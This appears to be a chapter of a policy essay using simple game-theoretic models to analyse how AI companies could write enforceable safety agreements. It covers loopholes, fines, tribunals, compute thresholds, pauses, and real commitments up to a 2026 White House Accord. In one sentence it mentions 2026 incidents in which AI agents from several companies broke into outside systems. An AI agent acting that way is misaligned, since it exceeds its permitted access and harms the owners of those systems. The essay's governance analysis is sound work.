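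Suppose an AI company has 100 safety researchers. Half run the tests an agreement requires, and half look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. If the company is fined for each missing test, it has a reason to move researchers from the second group to the first. This would improve its compliance record but might make its systems more dangerous. The company could hire more testers instead, but competition gives it a reason not to spend more on safety.

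The same theory suggests that an employer can restrict whatever competes with hard-to-measure work instead of rewarding the work itself. Among AI companies, safety work competes with speed, so a speed limit or a contract to share the prize could protect safety work that no outsider can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The signatories could likewise fine each other for missed tests and jointly fund an institute, on a fixed budget, to look for unknown dangers.

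### A loophole in the two-firm game

Suppose each firm in the two-firm game can now cut safety in two ways. An open cut breaches the contract and, as before, gains the firm 3 if its rival keeps up its safety effort. The other is a milder cut, the loophole, which the contract's wording doesn't cover. A firm that uses the loophole gains 1, and its rival loses 2.

Suppose half of all breaches are detected (p = 0.5) and the fine F is 12. A firm that openly cuts its safety effort pays an average fine of 6, which lowers its average payoff from 9 to 3. A firm that uses the loophole pays no fine and gets 7, more than the 6 it would get by keeping its safety effort. Raising the fine to 1,000 would not change this, because the fine does not apply to the loophole.

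If both firms use the loophole, each gets 6 + 1 − 2 = 5. That is better than the 4 each would get without a contract, so a contract with a loophole can still be worth signing. But if using the loophole reduced the rival's payoff by 3 instead of 2, each firm would get 4, the same as without a contract.

The firms could add a clause that requires each to carry out the contract in good faith, and let a tribunal apply it. If a firm is caught using the loophole, the tribunal finds it in breach with probability z. The average fine is then p × z × F, or 0.5 × z × 12 = 6z, which exceeds the gain of 1 if z is above 1/6. Because the fine is 12 times the gain, the tribunal can miss most of these breaches and still deter them.

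Tribunals also sometimes rule against honest firms. Suppose an honest firm faces a case half the time and loses one case in ten. Its average loss is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.6, which leaves it with 5.4. Each firm gains 2 from joint safety, well above that loss, so both would still sign.

However, such mistakes also weaken deterrence, since a firm that may be fined anyway has less reason to behave. It now compares 5.4 with the 7 − 6z it would get from the loophole, and prefers honesty only if z is above about 0.27. A larger fine lowers that figure but costs honest firms more:

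| Fine | Lowest z that deters the loophole | Average cost to an honest firm | Payoff to an honest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

With a fine of 24, the firms would do better to drop the good-faith clause and accept the loophole, which leaves each of them with 5. So if a tribunal makes many mistakes, the remedy is to improve the tribunal rather than raise the fine.

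### The terms an AI agreement would need

Any agreement to limit AI development would have to define which models it covers. The usual test for a "frontier model" is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic, used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But there is no standard threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training above a specified level, which ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

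A fixed limit on training computation also becomes less restrictive over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a company that stayed just below the limit could, two years after signing, build a model that would originally have needed about nine times the permitted computation. For this reason, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that a cap on training computation would not pause AI development, even if set below what developers commonly use.

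Companies can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem or giving it tools and memory. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the European threshold does not count the computing power used for this.

The amount of computation in a "training run" depends on where the count starts. A developer that trains an existing model further may count only its own part of the work. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by continued training, gives a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Nothing suggests that the model's developers were trying to avoid the rules, but a company that wanted to avoid them could divide one project into stages and call each a separate run.

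To prevent this, the draft treaty defines a training run broadly, as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main limit. The definition still leaves out improvements that do not change the parameters, such as better instructions to the model.

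The word "pause" doesn't specify what has to stop. If a pause covers only large training runs, a company can use the time to collect data, buy chips and test new methods on small models, then start a much larger run the day the pause ends. A waiting period that begins when training ends, as Anthropic's 14-day period does, has a similar weakness, because a company that keeps updating its model has some choice over when training ends.

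Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that a credible pause needs terms for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. In a contract, that phrase would be easy to exploit, because a company that did not want to stop could usually find some developer near enough to the frontier that was still going. *Coordinated Pausing* has the same difficulty. As Felstead describes it, when one company's model fails a test, the others pause work on similar models. Each would have a reason to argue that its own model was not similar.

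"Deployment" could mean only public release or also include use inside the company. If an agreement delays only public release, a company can use a new model to help build the next one while it waits. It can also release a model to selected customers and call this a trial. But if deployment means any use, a company would breach the agreement by running the model to test its safety.

The term "safety spending" leaves accountants the most discretion. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could count the whole cost as safety work. A company that owns its data centres can also set the price of the computing power it gives its safety team. Holmstrom and Milgrom give accounting figures as an example of a measure that people can influence without doing what the measure is meant to reward. Even honest accounts show only what a company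 spent, and it could meet a minimum by buying expensive computing time while its best researchers worked on capability.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 60 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. A rule's content is set before people act, whereas a judge determines a standard's content afterwards, when applying it. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less to interpret and apply. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when the same question comes up often, since drafting one rule settles many cases.

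AI companies start only a few very large training runs a year, and the technology changes from one to the next. Kaplow's reasoning favours standards over rules in these conditions. But a tribunal decides what a standard requires only after a company has acted, which may be too late. If it takes a year to decide that a training run was reckless, the company may have used the model to build two more by then.

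Rules also cover too much and too little at once. A cap on training computation could forbid a large but harmless weather model and allow a smaller model that is good at hacking. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use such thresholds anyway, mainly because the thresholds offer an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems early for closer attention.

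The companies could use a threshold in the same way. A company that crossed it would have to notify the others and submit to a review. All the companies, whether above or below the threshold, would also have a broader duty not to advance too fast for safety work to keep up. A company would therefore gain less by staying just under the threshold, since it would avoid only the automatic review.

Examples can make a broad duty easier to apply. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, advises lawyers to choose a vague term if the other party could get around a precise one. Where there are also good reasons for precision, as there are for a provision central to the deal, Thomas recommends adding precise illustrations. An agreement might define a pause as stopping all work that materially advances capability, then list large training runs, experiments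 with new training methods and automated research as examples of such work. A tribunal would then be more likely to recognize a close variation on these examples as a breach, and less likely to condemn an honest company.

### Lawsuits as a filter

Some vagueness is deliberate. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) studies acquisition contracts, which usually let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse change". Lawyers could replace that phrase with a number, such as a 20 percent fall in revenue, but seldom do. Revenue is easy to prove but only a rough guide to how a company is doing.

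Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of a dispute over a vague term can be useful because it discourages weak claims. When a lawsuit is expensive, a party will sue only if it has a good chance of winning. That chance depends partly on what really happened, which the party often knows better than the court does.

In the two-firm game, this could protect honest firms. Suppose the rival receives the fine of 12, and bringing a case costs it 3. The rival would win one in ten cases against an honest firm and collect 1.2 on average, so it would not sue. If z is 0.4, it would collect 4.8 on average from a firm that used the loophole, so it would sue. The honest firm would no longer lose 0.6 to wrongful fines, and using the loophole would still be unprofitable. But the rival would have to know whether the firm was honest.

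Choi and Triantis emphasize that the filter works only if legal costs are proportionate to the stakes, and between AI companies they would probably be far too low. According to figures derived from Gan's model, the fine for a one-month head start would have to exceed $21 billion. A one-in-ten chance of collecting that much is worth more than $2 billion, and hardly any lawsuit costs as much. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to accuse honest rivals, and a lawsuit might also reveal something about a competitor's research.

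The signatories could fix this by making a claimant forfeit 3 whenever it lost. A claim against an honest firm would then lose 1.5 on average, even with no legal costs, while a claim against a firm that used the loophole would gain 3. The forfeit could rise in line with the fine, so this would work for sums in the billions too. However, a small signatory might not dare to sue a large one, even with good evidence.

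The contract can also specify who must prove what. Scott and Triantis (2005) observe in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* that vague terms move costs from drafting to litigation, and that parties can make litigation more cost-effective by agreeing on burdens of proof in advance. An accused AI company has the training records, so the contract could require it to show that it acted in good faith. This would help catch companies that used the loophole, but it would also lead to more rulings against honest companies that kept poor records.

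### Experts and scheduled revision

The companies could also leave technical questions to a specialist instead of lawyers. In expert determination, a specialist named in the contract decides a question, such as whether two training runs are really one, and the parties accept the answer as final. A good expert would recognize more breaches than a judge and wrongly condemn fewer honest companies. A company unsure about a new method could also ask the expert for a ruling before using it. Each ruling would serve as a rule for the next case. But experts can only be as certain as the science allows, as METR's inconclusive finding on Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows.

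*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further by limiting developers, above 10^22 FLOP, to training methods on a list approved by a technical body. A method that nobody foresaw is therefore forbidden until the technical body approves it, rather than allowed by default. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this moves residual control from the developers to the technical body. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

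A list like this leaves fewer loopholes than any definition could, but it has serious drawbacks in a contract between companies. They would have to disclose their best ideas to a body that also works for their rivals. Along with dangerous methods, the body would delay harmless ones, including some that would make AI safer.

Scheduled revision is less intrusive. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit could fall threefold a year too. But a fixed schedule alone could fall behind a sudden advance. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. The treaty therefore allows the head of its technical body to change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless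 the governing council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the change.

Vetoes would be a serious problem in a contract between companies, because a company that had found a profitable loophole could refuse to close it. The contract's default when companies fail to agree therefore matters more than how often they meet. If the old limit stays in force, the company with the loophole gains from delay, but if the limit automatically drops for everyone, that company has a reason to negotiate.

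### Signing before the terms are clear

Companies that insist on precise terms may never sign anything. If experts cannot agree on a limit to within a factor of a thousand, rival companies could argue over one for years. Vague terms let them start with what they agree on, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they made important terms of their partnership depend on the arrival of AGI. In the two-firm game, each firm gets 5 under a contract with a loophole and 4 with no contract, so signing a flawed agreement now may be better than waiting a year for a perfect one.

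Negotiating exact terms can also give secrets away. A company that demands an exception for a training method has probably told its rivals that it uses the method. Thomas recommends vague wording where a precise term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal, and both are likely in talks between AI companies.

But vagueness also suits a company that plans to exploit it. Thomas's decision tree begins with whether a vague term would give the client a material strategic advantage. If it would, Thomas advises using one. The other signatories cannot easily tell whether a company wants a loose definition to protect its secrets or to leave itself a way out.

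Vague terms are most dangerous when they hide a disagreement about what the companies must do. Suppose one company thinks a pause covers internal research and another thinks it doesn't. Each follows its own reading, and the first soon concludes that the second is cheating. If the first company responds by racing, the agreement collapses even though nobody meant to break it. Meanwhile, legislators may have delayed a law because they thought the companies had solved the problem.

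Before they sign, the companies could guard against a signatory using a vague term to escape its obligations. Each would write down how a tribunal should decide a few awkward cases, such as a model trained in two stages or one that only the company's own researchers use. If their answers match, the companies can leave the term vague and attach the cases as illustrations. If the answers differ, the companies have not yet agreed on what they would be giving up.

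## How AI companies' promises have been worded and kept

Microsoft and OpenAI did not agree in advance how they would recognise AGI, although their partnership contract depended on it. A court could have enforced that contract, but most of the safety promises AI companies have made since 2023 are not legally binding.

### A contract that turned on "AGI"

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Its rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People could argue about which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether a system that sometimes asks for help is highly autonomous.

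OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, since Microsoft would lose its rights to any technology developed afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about this. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies had defined AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but a popular enough chatbot could earn that much without being able to do most people's jobs.

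In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would also matter less, because Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. PPC Land reported that Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

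The panel changed who had the last word but left the definition as it was. In February 2026, the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same". Two months later, they agreed on terms that no longer relied on it for payments or exclusive rights:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and lasts until 2032 | Not exclusive, and lasts until 2032 |
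| Sales through rival cloud companies | Microsoft has exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue until 2030, up to a total cap |

The new payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The payment wording alone does not settle whether AGI would still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

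Dates and a cap suited the two partners because they mainly needed to know how long the money and exclusive rights would last. Dates would be harder to use in a safety contract because a dangerous capability may arrive before or after any date the signatories choose.

An expert panel would be more useful, but it would need more power than this one, which could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. That was enough to protect Microsoft from a premature declaration. But if a safety contract required companies to slow down at a certain level of capability, a company would gain by declaring late or never, so the panel would need the power to start an inquiry itself.

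Microsoft and OpenAI settled their differences by bargaining. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute a deal between OpenAI and Amazon but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling them, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. This compromise did little harm to anyone outside the two companies, but if two companies settled a safety dispute by trading money for weaker testing, the public would bear some of the risk.

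### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangers before release, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model
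- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society
- develop AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

Some AI companies' promises are so vague that they are hard to break. For example, a company that promises to invest in security without saying how much can keep that promise by spending almost any amount.

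The scope was also unclear. Commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would soon cover nearly every important new model. If it meant the time of each release, they would cover only a model more powerful than all others, and a company just behind the leader could release its model without having to follow them.

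In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

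A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had met the criteria. It does not prove that the company left its weights unprotected, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A company can also earn a high score by publishing a great deal about its testing and still test badly. The researchers also could not observe what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had already published test results for GPT-4 before it made any promise to the White House.

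The scores therefore measure openness better than safety. This limitation is still useful to know when designing a contract, because a tribunal would lack the same evidence unless the contract required signatories to keep records and show them to an inspector.

### A promise to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for risks it considered intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The group was broader than the White House group because it included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.

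As worded, this is a promise to give up the race when it becomes too dangerous, but each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but each would decide when to use the exceptions, which cover disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

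The companies had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Musk's xAI published a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a framework during 2025, and that most efforts to manage risk remained voluntary.

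The clearest dispute over compliance concerned what counts as a release. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company regarded the release as experimental, although the public could already use the model. The model card followed about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

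In July 2023, OpenAI said that over four years it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The percentage could mislead, because the words "to date" limited the pledge to computing power OpenAI had obtained by mid-2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. Even so, people familiar with the team responsible for this work told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received anything close to the promised amount. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team after both of its leaders resigned.

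### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor does not match them. The clauses differ in what triggers them and in how far a company may lower its safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

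Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which says that its use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This wording does not specify how many organizations have to adopt them, how similar the protocols have to be, or how far Google could depart from its own protocols if others fell short.

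Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In the repeated two-firm game, a clause like this can help because a company has less to gain from cutting safeguards if it knows its rival will respond. But the response has to follow a real cut for this to work, and each of these companies judges for itself whether the condition holds. Anthropic's clause could apply before a rival had done anything wrong, because it was enough for the rival to be "on track" to do so. Two companies with such a clause could each lower their safeguards because they expected the other to.

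OpenAI's minimum protects against a downward spiral because it requires a company to keep its safeguards above its competitor's. Suppose company A's safeguards are at level 10 and company B's are at 5. A can go down to 6 but no further. If B has the same clause, B cannot use it to go below 5, because its safeguards would have to stay above A's. Google's wording sets no such minimum, so the two companies could keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

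Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. That depends on where a catastrophe would come from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable firm, so if two equally capable firms are racing and one slows down, the risk stays the same. In Gan's model, every company's project adds its own hazard. If one of three companies cuts research from 50 to 0.06 percent of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule at the same level would achieve, but it is not negligible. The incidents of 2026, in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems, fit Gan's assumption better, at least for accidents of that kind.

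In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause dangerous development. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Anthropic said it made the change because policymakers had come to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

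This exception is much broader than the one in the earlier policy, because a rival close behind now releases Anthropic from its promise even if the rival has done nothing dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the dangerous ones, and a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. The revised promise therefore applies mainly when Anthropic would lose least by pausing. The company's reasons are understandable and consistent with its later offer to pause if others verifiably did so, but every company in a prisoner's dilemma has the same reasons for cutting safety.

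### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The two-page document commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes:

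- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers want, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
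- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The words "as intended" matter most because the auditor compares a company's controls with the company's own intentions and does not have to judge whether those intentions are adequate. A company that planned weak monitoring and carried it out as planned could pass. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators, but its clause on auditors does not promise them employee-like access.

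The accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
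| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review whether it is complying |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor has achieved anything. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company writes its own minimum standards. The commitment on the board committee is weaker than the rest because the companies only "will aim to" have it meet, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

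The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, while Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

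Gan argues that enforcing the accord would not be enough to slow the race, because each company would still have as much to gain from speeding up as it did before. Turning the accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

The accord could still reduce risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. But even if every company spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, far more than the accord asks for, the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

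The result is modest partly because the companies speed up. With more safety research, a month of delay removes less hazard, so fewer delays seem worthwhile to a racing company. Gan's equations imply a risk of about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent of computing power, so the speed-up adds roughly 8 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes from a race that was already very fast.

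Audits could also help companies learn more from the same amount of safety research. Gan's results for that case show a similar pattern:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept the same speed | Research share they choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times as high | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times as high | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

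The companies undo between a quarter and a third of the improvement by speeding up. Most of it remains, so an accord that does not slow the race could still save many lives. Gan's model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work, so it leaves open whether this accord will make safety research more productive.

The companies also do not have to publish what their auditors find. If rivals cannot see the results, the audits will not reassure them that a competitor is holding back, and Fudenberg and Koh's argument for pacing without a contract depends on that reassurance.

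### What changes when a promise is binding

Anthropic could weaken its pause pledge without anyone else's consent, whereas OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change their contract and had to give something in return. If Anthropic had made its pledge in a safety contract with a rival, the rival could have refused to release it or demanded a replacement pledge. This comparison rests on a single contract, which was about money and technology.

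California has made some company promises partly binding. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also tiny compared with the $21 billion that a one-month head start might be worth, based on Gan's figures.

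The voluntary promises provide little evidence about how companies would respond to a large penalty, because no AI company has yet had to choose between keeping a safety promise and paying billions to break it. Companies might take a binding version of the Seoul commitments far more seriously than the voluntary one, but they might also refuse to sign it or have their lawyers negotiate narrower terms.

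The high scores do not prove that a contract would work either. Companies can promise mainly what they already do, and keeping such promises is weak evidence of whether they would accept a real sacrifice. Cases in which a promise became burdensome to keep, such as OpenAI's computing pledge and Anthropic's pause, are more informative, but there are only a few. Critics and journalists also notice broken promises more readily than promises that a company quietly kept despite the burden.

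The disputes over wording are more directly relevant to contracts. A tribunal applying the Seoul commitments to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to decide whether a public but "experimental" release counted as deployment, and how soon Google had to report publicly on its tests. Google could have argued that three weeks was soon enough, since the companies had not agreed on a deadline.

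## Who signs and what outsiders do

Fines, tribunals and careful definitions apply only to the companies that have signed. A contract that can stop signatories from leaving still cannot make other companies join. A company that stays out benefits from its rivals' restraint without slowing its own development.

### Ten firms and a group of three

Economists have studied this problem mainly for environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett modeled treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. An agreement is stable in such models if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The reasoning also applies to companies. Economists had already used the first condition, internal stability, to study markets with a few large firms, according to *Model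 of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010).

In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten firms are racing. When one firm restrains itself, the danger falls by an amount worth 1 to every firm, including itself, but the restrained firm loses 2.5. No firm would do this alone, because it would lose 1.5 overall. If all ten did it, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The members of a group decide together, and they hold back only if that leaves them better off than a race would.

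| Firms in the group | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they would lose 0.5, so they race) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none left |

The stable group has three members. If one of them left, the other two would give up, and the leaver would drop from 0.5 to 0. In a group of four, each member gets 1.5, but one that left would get 3, because the other three would still gain by carrying on. In any group larger than three, a firm that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only 1.

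A binding contract would stop the fourth firm from leaving, but the firm knows before it signs that it would gain 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. So three firms sign, and the ten together gain 22.5 out of a possible 75. Even that is optimistic, because every firm would rather be one of the seven outsiders and may wait for others to sign first.

More realistic assumptions do not help much. With the benefit and cost curves that economists often use, a stable agreement has at most four members, however many countries there are, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). Larger groups form when restraint costs more, but they achieve less for their members. At a cost of 6.5 instead of 2.5, seven firms would sign, each would gain 0.5, and even full membership would bring each firm only 3.5. A long list of signatories is therefore weak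 evidence that an agreement achieves much. The White House Accord has six signatories, and none of its terms call for them to slow down.

The AI frontier has far fewer than ten companies, which makes agreement easier. If the example had only three firms, the stable group would be the whole industry. But AI companies also compete with each other. Outsiders to a climate treaty only enjoy the cleaner air, while outsiders to an AI contract can also take the signatories' customers. Suppose each outsider in the ten-firm example takes 0.1 from each signatory. Three signatories facing seven outsiders would then each end up with 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so a fourth firm would have to sign before any of them gained. Competition would therefore make the agreement harder to start, but larger if it formed.

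### Contracts that need every signature

The usual remedy is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. Each firm then compares 7.5 with nothing, so it signs.

The weakness is that if one firm refuses and the contract lapses, the other nine can write a new one the next day. Those nine would gain 6.5 each, and the holdout would get 9, more than the 7.5 it would have got by signing. A firm that expects this will refuse. The same reasoning applies to a contract among nine, since eight would still gain 5.5 each, and so on down to three. A three-firm contract is the first that a refusal would end, because the remaining two would have nothing to gain by continuing.

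The clause does work in the two-firm game. A firm that kept up its safety effort alone would get a payoff of 2 instead of 4, so nobody would expect it to go ahead without the other firm. A clause like this suits a small group that needs every member.

An assurance contract takes effect only when enough parties have signed it. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. Such contracts remove the fear of being the only one to contribute. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused, which Felstead attributes to the companies' doubts that the others would follow. An assurance contract could have removed those doubts, but it would not have helped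 with a company that wanted to keep training while the others paused.

The firms could make their threat more believable by each depositing more than 6.5, which would go to a charity if they went ahead without all ten. The charity would need a legal right to the money, or the remaining nine could agree to cancel the arrangement. But this gives every company a veto, including one that thinks the danger is exaggerated and would never sign. An agreement that needed only eight of the ten firms could survive two such refusals, though firms might then compete to be the two that stay out.

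Paying outsiders to join looks more promising, and a binding contract helps here because it prevents members that agreed to pay from leaving instead. If a fourth firm joins, the three existing members gain 1 each and the newcomer gives up 1.5, so they can pay it 1.5 and still come out ahead. Three founders who recruited the other seven this way would pay 3.5 each and end up with 4 each, while each recruit would end up with 9. Everyone would do better than with a group of three. The payments could come out of a shared prize. But it may be hard to find three founders when recruits do so much better, and a company could stall negotiations to get a larger payment.

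### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so. This statement resembles one side of an assurance contract, but it is only a prediction about the company's own behaviour, with no named partner, date or penalty. If every company said the same, they could all slow down or all keep racing without breaking their word, since each could be waiting for the others. A contract avoids this problem by starting everyone's obligations at the same time.

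OpenAI had published a different view the day before. In a report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, it argued that no single company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances and that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that Anthropic did not really want a pause and was thinking of its expected stock market listing. The offer is weak evidence of whether Anthropic wants a pause, because a company risks little by offering one on a condition that is unlikely to be met. Signing an assurance contract would be stronger evidence, as long as the contract had a real chance of taking effect.

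The list of companies that would have to take part has become shorter since June, when Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this an extremely complex process of arms control. Amodei's September plan left agreements with authoritarian governments to a separate step.

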